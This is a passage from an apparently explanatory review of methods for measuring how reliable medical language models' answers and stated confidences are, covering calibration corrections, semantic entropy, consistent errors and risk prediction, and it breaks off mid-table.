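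The 14.1% also depends on MetaMedQA's unusual design. The right answer to 162 of its questions is "I don't know or cannot answer", and 100 of these concern an organ that does not exist. The prompts did not warn the models about such questions. GPT-6 Sol chose the right option for 14 of the 162 and Jev for 17, so 148 of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors were on these questions. The other 89 errors can account for at most 89 of its 180 confident mistakes, so at least 91 were on unanswerable questions. The 14.1% therefore partly measures medical knowledge and partly measures how rarely the model detects a problem with the question. Failing to detect such problems also matters in a clinic, where descriptions of patients often lack essential information.

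Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that GPT-6 Sol was 2 percentage points more accurate on MetaMedQA with reasoning than without it, but the share of answers it gave a confidence of 0.9 or more rose by 6.5 points. They ran each test once, with a single prompt, and used the published answer keys unchanged.

### Correcting stated confidence afterwards

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better instructions reduce overconfidence in open models that answer questions about medical images. The researchers told the models to reason step by step, warned them of penalties for mistakes or asked for their confidence in several stages, but none of these instructions consistently improved calibration. Asking for several candidate answers, each with its own probability, helped a little.

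A simple correction after the fact worked much better. In Platt scaling, one takes a set of answers that somebody has already checked and fits a curve that converts the stated confidence q into a corrected one:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(aq + b))

Fitting chooses a and b so that the corrected numbers match how often the answers were right. For example, a = 4 and b = −3.2 would turn 80% into 50%, 90% into 60% and 100% into 69%. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Platt scaling cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers such as yes or no, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions.

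The AUROC stayed the same, since the correction doesn't change the order of the answers. To improve the order, Byun and colleagues added a score for whether the answer was grounded in the image rather than a plausible guess from the question alone. This raised the AUROC of stated confidence on open-ended questions by about 10 points on average.

A correction also applies only to questions like those used to fit it. When GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9, it was wrong 14.1% of the time on MetaMedQA and 8.9% on DiagnosisArena-MCQ, so a curve fitted to one test would be inaccurate on the other. A hospital would need checked answers from its own cases, and would probably need new answers whenever the model changed.

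### Signs of doubt in the written reasoning

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait, but that murmur is usually diastolic" before they settle on an answer. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tried to turn such signs into a confidence. They counted three things in each response: the tokens in the reasoning, the questions the model put to itself, and the occurrences of the word "Wait". They then fitted a linear formula that predicts from these counts whether the answer is right, using 40% of the questions for fitting and the remaining 60% for testing. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, an open reasoning model, the formula was

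confidence = 0.827 − 0.093 × length − 0.020 × questions − 0.084 × waits

with each count converted to a common scale. A response that has the value 0 on all three gets a confidence of 83%, and one with the value 1 on all three gets 63%.

On common specialties, this method beat those based on token probabilities for both DeepSeek-R1-70B and a second open model, s1.1-32B. It did nearly as well as semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers and needed ten answers to each question. The method requires the model's full reasoning, which some commercial providers don't show, and a set of checked answers to fit the formula.

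The formula also has to be fitted to each model separately. For s1.1-32B the weight on "Wait" was +0.071, so the word counted slightly in favour of the answer, while for DeepSeek-R1-70B it counted against. Longer reasoning counted against the answer in both models. In less common specialties the method still worked for DeepSeek-R1-70B but brought little improvement for s1.1-32B.

More seriously, the reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Testoni and Calixto print a response from DeepSeek-R1-70B about a 28-year-old man with ripping chest pain, in which the model has to pick the heart murmur he most likely has. The prompt required the model to start with the letter of its choice, and the response opens with "C". The model then raises several objections, each with a "Wait", and ends at C again. Because this reasoning came after the first letter, it could not have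 led to it. The model also mistakenly rejects a diastolic murmur on the grounds that none of the options is diastolic, although option B is.

Counting words cannot detect a mistake like that. It can still be useful, because the formula requires only that models write more when they are about to be wrong. But a doctor who reads the reasoning to judge the answer is relying on it to be a true account.

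### How reliability changes with the specialty

Testoni and Calixto also examined whether a measure that works in one branch of medicine works in another. They gave ten open models 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties, from cardiology to occupational therapy, and sorted the questions into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic tests, definitions, procedures and other. Most of the single-answer measures did badly at both calibration and discrimination, so the researchers used semantic entropy to compare specialties.

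The quality of the uncertainty estimates varied widely, and a model's accuracy did not reliably predict it. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right 89% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, answered only about half of the questions correctly but was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model adapted to medicine, was the most accurate on questions about procedures, but its uncertainty estimates there were the worst.

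The researchers also tested three OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, which is now old, answered 89% of cardiology questions and 90% of gastroenterology questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.90 for cardiology and 0.75 for gastroenterology. Some of that difference is probably chance, because each specialty had only 145 questions and so each AUROC is based on about 15 wrong answers.

All ten open models scored between 27% and 35% in speech and language pathology, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although several reached about 90% in other fields. GPT-4.1 scored 31%. When models of such different sizes and training all score this low on the same 130 questions, the answer key should be checked. A hospital that read only the overall average would see neither these low scores nor the difference between cardiology and gastroenterology.

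### Rewarding a model for accurate confidence

If models state poor confidences, one can try to train them to state better ones. Developers commonly train reasoning models by letting them answer many questions and rewarding each right answer with 1 and each wrong one with 0. Under that rule a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q as well, and changed the reward to

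R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% now earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward works out as

E(R) = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected R by stating q = p, for the reason given in the previous section, and the maximum is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term of R, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

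*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic score instead. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer scores log(q) and a wrong one scores log(1 − q), so a wrong answer scores −2.3 at 90% confidence and −4.6 at 99%. This penalizes extreme overconfidence much more than the Brier score does, but it combines poorly with a reward for being right. If a right answer also received a reward of 1, an answer with an even chance of being right, given at 50% confidence, would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score 0. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model answer first, holding that answer fixed, and training only the confidence. They report much better calibration, including on kinds of questions the model had not trained on.

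Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37. With the new reward, it was right 62.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.03, and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. Telling the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement in ECE came from training with the new reward.

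On six other sets of questions, none of them medical, the ECE was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still too wide for a doctor to rely on the model's stated confidence. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

### Training a model to notice missing evidence

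All the methods so far produce a number, such as 70%, but a doctor also needs to know what evidence is missing to decide what to do next. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models, called ConfiDx, to compare a patient's notes with the official criteria for a disease and report when the evidence does not satisfy them. For the breathless woman, such a model should report that a lung clot is likely but that nobody has done the scan that would confirm it.

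The researchers took hospital notes, mostly from Boston, and removed the diagnosis from each. A system of language models marked the passages that supported the diagnosis according to the criteria, and doctors checked samples of the results. In half of the notes, the researchers then deleted some of this evidence and labelled the case uncertain. They trained four open models with 70 billion parameters on about 17,000 notes covering 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. The models had to output a diagnosis, an explanation of it, a judgement of whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, an explanation of what was missing.

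Before this training, the best of the four models scored 0.06 out of 1 for recognising uncertainty. Half of the cases were uncertain, so random guessing would be right half of the time. The low score therefore suggests that the measure requires more than a yes or no, presumably the right diagnosis as well. After training, the scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.66. The average was lower on notes from a hospital in Minnesota (0.50) and on six diseases that were not in the training data (0.47). The models were worse at explaining the uncertainty, scoring at most 0.25 even on diseases in the training data.

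Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 20 published case reports. Each model received the correct diagnosis and the criteria, and only had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. The larger models were right in 45% to 65% of cases and the ConfiDx models in 80% to 90%. Each case accounts for 5 percentage points of a model's score, and stronger general models have since appeared.

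In a further test, doctors diagnosed 200 cases, and ConfiDx then gave its own view after seeing their diagnoses. The doctors were wrong in 10 of the 158 cases where ConfiDx agreed with them and in 28 of the 42 where it disagreed. Disagreement was thus a strong warning sign, but seeing the model's output did little to improve the doctors' diagnoses. It did more to help them recognise that the evidence was incomplete.

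The main weakness of ConfiDx is that its uncertain cases are artificial. The researchers created them by deleting sentences from complete notes. In real notes, evidence may be missing because nobody asked the question or because the patient's illness does not match the textbook description. The method also needs written criteria, and the researchers left out diseases that have no clear ones.

### Hard questions about medical images

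In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) applied Brier-based training to questions about medical images. They had the model answer each question ten times and used the share of right answers as the target for its stated confidence. They repeated this with a black rectangle in place of the image, and with different wrong options. If the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 30% when the image is removed, its confidence should also fall by 50 points. This is meant to stop the model from being confident in an answer when it has hardly used the image.

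On the easiest of three tests, the training raised the AUROC of MedGemma-4B from 0.63 to 0.93 and that of Qwen2-VL-7B from 0.57 to 0.88. On the hardest test, MedXpertQA, the researchers tried five methods on each of the two models, and every AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

Calibration on the same questions still improved. MedGemma-4B's ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.18 because the model no longer reported high confidence in answers that were usually wrong. A doctor could tell from the lower confidence not to rely on the model for such questions at all, but could not use it to find the quarter or so of the answers that were right.

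The likely reason is that the models could barely answer these questions. Their accuracy was 18% to 24%, about what random guessing would give. If a right answer is mostly luck, nothing in the model distinguishes it from a wrong one. Both models were also small. GPT-6 Sol was right on 82% of the difficult written cases in DiagnosisArena-MCQ and had an AUROC of 0.77 on them, so a stronger model might do better than chance on the hard images too.

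## Agreement among repeated answers

Asking a model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary between runs, which a single answer can't show. The answers should match if the training text strongly supports one of them, and vary widely if the model is close to guessing. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any commercial model. Token probabilities move towards 1 once the written reasoning has named a diagnosis. Repeated answers avoid this problem because the model starts its reasoning afresh each time and may reach a different diagnosis.

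### Counting ten answers

Suppose a hospital's software gives the model the case of the breathless woman ten times at temperature 1. Six answers are pulmonary embolism, three are pneumonia and one is heart failure. Sample agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one, here 6/10 = 0.6.

That figure ignores how the other four answers are spread. Entropy takes every answer into account:

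H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. The three diagnoses contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy H is 0.90. With ten answers, H ranges from 0 when all agree to ln 10 = 2.30 when all differ. If the other four answers had named four different diseases, sample agreement would still be 0.6, but H would be 1.23.

Sample agreement runs from 0 to 1 and can be used directly as a confidence score. Entropy can rank answers, but it is not a probability, so it must be converted to one before it can be compared with accuracy. Platt scaling, for example, does this by fitting a curve to answers already checked for correctness.

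Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If the model names pulmonary embolism 60% of the time in the long run, the standard error of its share among ten answers is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.15, so the next ten could easily include five or eight. The temperature matters too, since lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would raise the expected share of pulmonary embolism to 0.78 without adding any medical knowledge. A hospital can therefore interpret an agreement of 0.8 only by comparing it with checked answers collected at the same settings. (Estimates of a quantity such as heart rate don't fall into groups, so there one measures their spread instead.)

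### Grouping answers by meaning

The count above treats all six embolism answers as identical. Suppose the model wrote "pulmonary embolism" three times, "PE" twice and "a blood clot in the lung" once. A program that compares answers letter by letter would count five different answers, with "pulmonary embolism" and "pneumonia" tied at three each. Sample agreement would be 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the entropy would be 1.50 instead of 0.90.

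Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues designed to detect confabulations, removes differences of wording first. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate several answers (Farquhar and colleagues used ten) at temperature 1.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Take the next answer and ask a language model whether it implies the first member of an existing group, and whether that member implies it.
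4. If both hold, add the answer to the group. If not, try the next group, and start a new one if none fits.
5. Add up the probability of each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

With access to token probabilities, the probability of a group C is the sum over the different answers s in it:

P(C) = Σ_{s in C} P(s)

In the previous section's example, the model gave three names for a lung clot probabilities of 0.48, 0.22 and 0.12, and pneumonia 0.16. The two groups have 0.82 and 0.16, or 0.84 and 0.16 once they are scaled to add up to 1, and the semantic entropy is 0.45. Treating the four texts as four different answers would give 1.24. (In practice Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer, to correct for its length.)

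A version called discrete semantic entropy doesn't use token probabilities. It replaces P(C) with the share of answers that fall in the group, as in the hand calculation above. In the original experiments, it worked about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

The test of mutual implication can divide answers into too many groups. Suppose three of the six embolism answers add that the clot came from a vein in the leg. The longer answer implies the shorter one but not the other way round, so the six answers form two groups of three. Agreement falls to 0.3 and the entropy rises to 1.31, even though a doctor deciding whether to order a scan doesn't need to know where the clot came from. Farquhar and colleagues found this problem with a question about the launch of a television service. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, and the method wrongly flagged the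 model as uncertain.

Longer replies need another step, because two versions of a paragraph may differ only in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues had a model break each biography written by GPT-4 into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated three new answers to each question and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. For the breathless woman, the diagnosis and the enoxaparin dose would each need their own questions.

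### The 2024 experiments and a 2026 successor

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on open models of the time, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions and simple mathematics. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, as did asking the model whether its own answer was true and training a classifier on the model's internal activations. The classifier did worse on kinds of question it had not been trained on. Those models are long obsolete, but the comparison showed that differences in wording had been obscuring much of the useful signal.

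Researchers have since tried to make the grouping less rigid. The original procedure forces every answer into exactly one group, and the result can depend on the order in which the answers arrive. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, score the similarity of every pair of answers between 0 and 1 and let each answer belong partly to several groups. They then replace the usual entropy with the Rényi entropy:

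U = (1 / (1 − α)) × ln Σ_i λ_i^α

Here λ_i are the weights of the meanings, and α controls how much common meanings count relative to rare ones. With α = 2 and separate groups weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squared weights add up to 0.46, which is the chance that two answers agree, and U = −ln 0.46 = 0.78. Li and Du instead calculate the weights from overlapping groups, so "clot in the lung" and "clot in the lung from a leg vein" no longer count as unrelated.

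On four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, Li and Du's method raised the average AUROC by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points over semantic entropy. On biomedical questions, the gain was 0.7 to 3.5 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from using graded similarity in any form, because a much simpler measure in the same test, the average similarity between pairs of answers, came within 0.4 to 0.6 points of the new method. Li and Du chose α = 2 after trying several values on the same question sets, which may slightly inflate their result.

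### Clinical tests

An early clinical study compared stated confidence, token probability and sample agreement on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models had to name a diagnosis or choose a treatment without answer options. The questions came from the US licensing exam, published hospital cases and scenarios written by physicians, and physicians graded the answers. To measure sample agreement, the study had each model answer every question 15 times.

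Agreement among repeated answers usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence or token probability did. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 for diagnoses, depending on the model, and 0.56 to 0.75 for treatments. Stated confidence did best for Llama 3's diagnoses, and token probability did best for Llama 2's treatments. Most measures did worse on treatments, perhaps because several treatments can be partly right, so a model's answers may vary even when it doesn't lack the relevant knowledge.

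Calibration depended on how the researchers measured agreement. When GPT-4 counted the answers that matched the most common one, their share was fairly close to the observed accuracy. When the researchers converted each answer to a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, nearly all the scores fell between 0.8 and 1, so they could not be used as probabilities without correction. All four models have been superseded, and GPT-4 got only 32% of the published hospital cases right, so the ranking of the three methods may not hold for current models.

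Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested the discrete version on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times, and the researchers discarded questions whose answers had an entropy above a set limit. With the base-10 logarithms they used, the ten answers about the breathless woman would have an entropy of 0.39, which would pass their looser limit of 0.6 but not the stricter one of 0.3.

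With the stricter limit, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all questions to 76.3% on the 334 it still answered. GPT-4.1's rose from 54.8% to 63.8% on 499 questions. But the filter worked largely by removing questions from hard categories. GPT-4o kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan, where it had been right 82% of the time, and only 11 of 125 about what was abnormal in the image, where it had been right 14% of the time. If its accuracy within each category had stayed the same, the change in the mix of questions would have raised its overall accuracy to about 69%. Roughly 18 of the 25 points gained therefore came from answering a larger share of questions in easy categories. A hospital could identify those categories without asking each question 15 times.

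Questions about abnormalities are the closest to diagnosis. GPT-4.1 answered 12.8% of them correctly. Of the 31 it answered most consistently, it got three right (9.7%).

### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose the hospital's software queries a model ten times for the breathless woman's enoxaparin dose, and all ten answers are 80 mg every 12 hours. Texts about the drug often repeat this standard dose, so a model could easily give it repeatedly. Sample agreement is 1 and the entropy is 0, but the dose is too high for her kidney function.

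Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all meant the same as the model's most probable answer, which was wrong. Semantic entropy separated other errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and question set. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is no better than guessing.

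The second result follows almost entirely from the definition. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. Measures that don't rely on repetition also did worse, which is more informative. The AUROC of token probability fell from 0.65–0.86 on inconsistent errors to 0.46–0.63 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better, at 0.53 to 0.75. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. Repeating the question may therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes as models improve.

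Common misconceptions cause the same problem. *TruthfulQA* is a set of questions that people often get wrong, and models learn some of these wrong answers from their training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on these questions. Training models to follow instructions may also contribute. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of a class of confident errors from instruction-trained models persisted when the researchers asked ten more times. Among answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, agreement had an AUROC of 0.54 for one small model and 0.52 for another.

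Larger commercial models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from the GPT-4.1 family by asking each question 50 times. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's answers showed at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but about as accurate, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time.

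In a smaller check on 48 of the science questions, Ding found the same pattern in newer models from Anthropic. High-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions are exceptionally hard, and a few have doubtful answer keys, so error rates on routine medical questions are probably lower. Still, these results show that 80% agreement does not mean an 80% chance of being right.

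### Questions built to defeat habit

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, looked for medical questions that models would answer confidently but wrongly. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, in which familiar details suggest a routine answer and another detail rules it out. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain, and GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible. In another, o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a cuff that doesn't exist. About half of the questions include an option to seek more information.

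In a test by Kim and colleagues, five physicians averaged 66% accuracy, and the best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%. The researchers ran every question 15 times, changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, and used the agreement among a model's answers as its confidence. All the leading models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller models were both less accurate and more overconfident.

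Kim and colleagues looked more closely at the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed. DeepSeek-R1 answered nine of these correctly in at least 11 of the 15 runs. It answered eight others correctly in four runs or fewer, and they call these confidently incorrect. The label applies even if the model chose different wrong options across runs, so it shows persistent failure but not necessarily high agreement.

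The set-up also favours high agreement. Kim and colleagues used a temperature of zero where they could, so the altered age was the main source of variation, and a few days' difference in an adult's age is unlikely to change a model's answer. At a higher temperature, the answers might have varied more and the models might have looked less overconfident. The models date from 2024 and the questions are deliberately strange, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how current models perform in ordinary clinics. The mechanism is more important than these figures. A familiar detail that leads a model to the routine answer will do so on every run, as with the standard dose of enoxaparin.

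### Reasoning models make fewer errors but repeat them more

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that models' wrong answers vary less across repeated runs when the models reason at length before answering, even though each run can take a different path. The experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else about the model. Each model answered mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions eight times.

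Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

C = Σ_a n_a (n_a − 1) / (n (n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give wrong answer a. If the breathless woman turns out to have pneumonia, seven of the ten answers were wrong: six were embolism and one was heart failure. Then C = (6 × 5 + 1 × 0) / (7 × 6) = 0.71.

Reasoning raised C for all ten pairings of a model with a question set. For the larger model, C rose from 0.61 to 0.74 on the difficult science questions that Ding also used, and from 0.59 to 0.77 on a broad set of questions with ten options each. C still rose when Althoubi compared only the questions that the model got wrong both with and without reasoning.

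Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A doctor using a reasoning model should therefore see fewer errors, but asking again is less likely to reveal those that remain. Althoubi tested, on eight models, seven ways of giving more weight to answers with higher confidence. Weighting did not reliably beat a simple majority vote in any of the 280 combinations.

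### What to change between repeats

Repeating a question word for word changes only the random sampling. Evaluators can also change the question or the model, and each change tests for a different weakness.

| What changes | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws only | Arbitrary guesses | Anything the model gets wrong on every run |
| Wording | Answers that depend on how the user describes the problem | Misconceptions that any wording triggers |
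| Order of facts or options | Answers that depend on position | Wrong beliefs about the content |
| The model | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that several models share |

Changes of wording matter most when patients describe their own symptoms. In the example of the severe headache and stiff neck, two similar descriptions led to very different advice. Repeating either description ten times might have produced perfect agreement and hidden the problem. The people who collected Ding's data wrote their own prompts, so the data give some idea of how well new wording exposes errors. On 50% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one person, and on 28% it was confidently wrong for everyone who asked. Many errors therefore persisted when the prompt changed, although only two or three people asked each question on average.

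To test the effect of position, Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 questions. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, and the model chose the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. The sample is small, but some of the apparent confidence evidently came from the option's letter rather than its content. The doctor's question has no options to shuffle, but software could move the knee operation from the start of the case description to the end. If most answers then switched from embolism to pneumonia, the original agreement would deserve little trust.

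Using several models is the most promising remedy for consistent errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, score the similarity of two answers from 0 to 1 and calculate

within-model uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of the comparison models

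The difference between a model's total uncertainty and its own uncertainty is the disagreement with other models that variation in its own answers can't explain. Suppose the first model always answers "pulmonary embolism", a second always gives the same answer and a third always answers "pneumonia". If different diagnoses have a similarity of 0, the first model's own uncertainty is 0, but its total uncertainty is 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

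Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, also ten in total. For models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks, by up to 0.15. On short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the tasks was clinical. The method helped least on tasks where good answers can differ, such as summaries, because the models then disagree even when they are all right. Treatment plans probably have the same problem.

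Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors of the larger Llama 3.1-70B. The overlap appeared much higher in Ding's results, where GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 science questions that both got wrong, about twice as often as chance would predict.

The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's consistent errors, including those on questions the second model got right, while Ding counted only questions that both models missed. Ding's questions also had only three wrong options each, whereas an open question has many possible wrong answers. A second model can therefore catch many errors that repetition misses, but a system that withholds answers only when the models disagree will still give the wrong answers they share.

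### What repetition costs

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. The software can request them all at once, so the doctor need not wait ten times as long, but grouping the answers takes further computation. If all ten differ, the procedure compares 45 pairs in both directions, using 90 short questions to a second model. A long reply multiplies the computation again, because each claim needs its own set of answers.

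Few methods seem to need more than ten answers. In Li and Du's test on a model with 1 billion parameters, the average AUROC rose from 0.73 with three answers to 0.77 with five and 0.81 with ten, and was still 0.81 with fifty.

The number of repeats can also vary from case to case. Software might collect more answers only when the first few differ. Ding simulated such a rule on the stored answers. It needed an average of 20 answers per question instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often. The rule saves the most answers on questions where the model always gives the same answer, including those where that answer is wrong.

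## Predicting a patient's risk from medical records

The methods in the previous two sections estimate whether an answer is right, but one patient's outcome cannot show whether a predicted risk was right. If the breathless woman's risk of dying in hospital really is 20%, four out of five patients like her survive.

### A risk and the confidence in it

If a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 20%, we can restate this as a prediction that she will survive, with 80% confidence. A patient with a 50% risk would then get the lowest possible confidence, even if researchers had established that risk from thousands of similar patients. Confidence in the outcome is therefore a poor measure of whether the risk estimate is accurate.

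Checking whether a predicted risk is accurate requires a large group of patients, because the number of deaths varies by chance. If 100 patients each have a true 20% risk of death, usually between 12 and 28 of them will die.

The correct risk also depends on the choice of group. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes a person's estimated risk as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. Suppose 20% of patients with the woman's age, heart rate and oxygen level die, but 30% of those who also have her poor kidney function. Both figures are correct, and a model that has her kidney results should give 30%.

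A predicted risk can also be imprecise because the model learned from too few patients, is an unsuitable type, or is used at a hospital that differs from the one that supplied its training data. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) retrained models 100 times to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. The same patient's predicted risk varied more between neural networks than between simpler logistic regression models, and it varied widely for high-risk patients. A patient whose predicted risk moves between 40% and 60% may get the same treatment, but the doctor shouldn't consider 50% a precise figure. Asking one language model for the risk ten times doesn't measure this variation, because all ten answers come from the same trained model.

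### Token probability as a disease risk

Pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result comes in. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can estimate this probability, using the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and heart failure in 11%.

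The researchers wrote out each patient's vital signs and blood tests as text and gave them to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B. They estimated risk in three ways. First, they asked the model whether the patient had the disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and compared the model's probabilities for the two letters. Second, they asked the model to state a percentage. Third, they trained XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, on the numbers that the model computes internally from the text. For comparison, they trained XGBoost on the original measurements.

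Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.50 and stated percentages 0.51, so neither ranked patients better than chance. The token probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition. Their ECE for sepsis was 0.07, slightly better than the conventional classifier's 0.09, but only because 43% of the patients had sepsis, which is fairly close to one third. For heart failure, which only 11% of the patients had, the ECE was 0.21 for one model and 0.25 for the other.

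The stated percentages depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Llama's percentages for heart failure had an ECE of 0.77, which fell to 0.01 when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description. One extra word is very unlikely to have taught the model to recognise heart failure, so it probably just started giving lower percentages in most cases. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* also found that predictions of death after a brain haemorrhage varied substantially with the prompt.

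XGBoost did much better when trained on the models' internal numbers, and for sepsis it nearly matched the version trained on the original measurements. Those numbers evidently contained useful information that the models' answers didn't reflect. But both versions of XGBoost were trained on this hospital's patients, while the language models had no such training.

### Newer models rank patients well but can overstate risk

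Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, tested much stronger models. From notes written in a patient's first 24 hours in hospital, DeepSeek-R1 predicted in-hospital death with an AUROC of 0.91 and GPT-5 with 0.90. GatorTron, a clinical model the researchers trained for the task, reached 0.88. The general models did worse on tables of measurements, where GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the best conventional model trained on all the data.

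A model can rank patients well and still give probabilities that are unusable as risks. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) adapted an open counterpart of Jev, the system that returns probabilities without writing text. The adapted model's confidence was well calibrated on three sets of medical questions, with an ECE of 0.03 to 0.06. It also ranked hospital patients by their risk of death about as well as XGBoost trained on up to 1,000 local cases (an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.90). But its average predicted risk of death was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died.

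The likely reason is that a multiple-choice question always has a right answer among its options, while a hospital's death rate depends on whom it admits, which one patient's record doesn't show. Lee and colleagues supplied this information by fitting Platt scaling to local patients, which cut the ECE from 0.286 to 0.007. With only 50 patients, the ECE was about 0.03, an average error of 3 percentage points, which is still larger than the death rate. A sample of 50 contains about one death, so it shows little more than that deaths are rare.

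### Moving a model to a hospital with fewer events

Suppose developers calibrate a model at a hospital where 20% of patients have the event, and a second hospital, where 5% do, starts to use it. For simplicity, the model gives only two risks, 10% and 50%, and each hospital has 16,000 patients:

| Predicted risk | First hospital: patients | Events | Share | Second hospital: patients | Events | Share |
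|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
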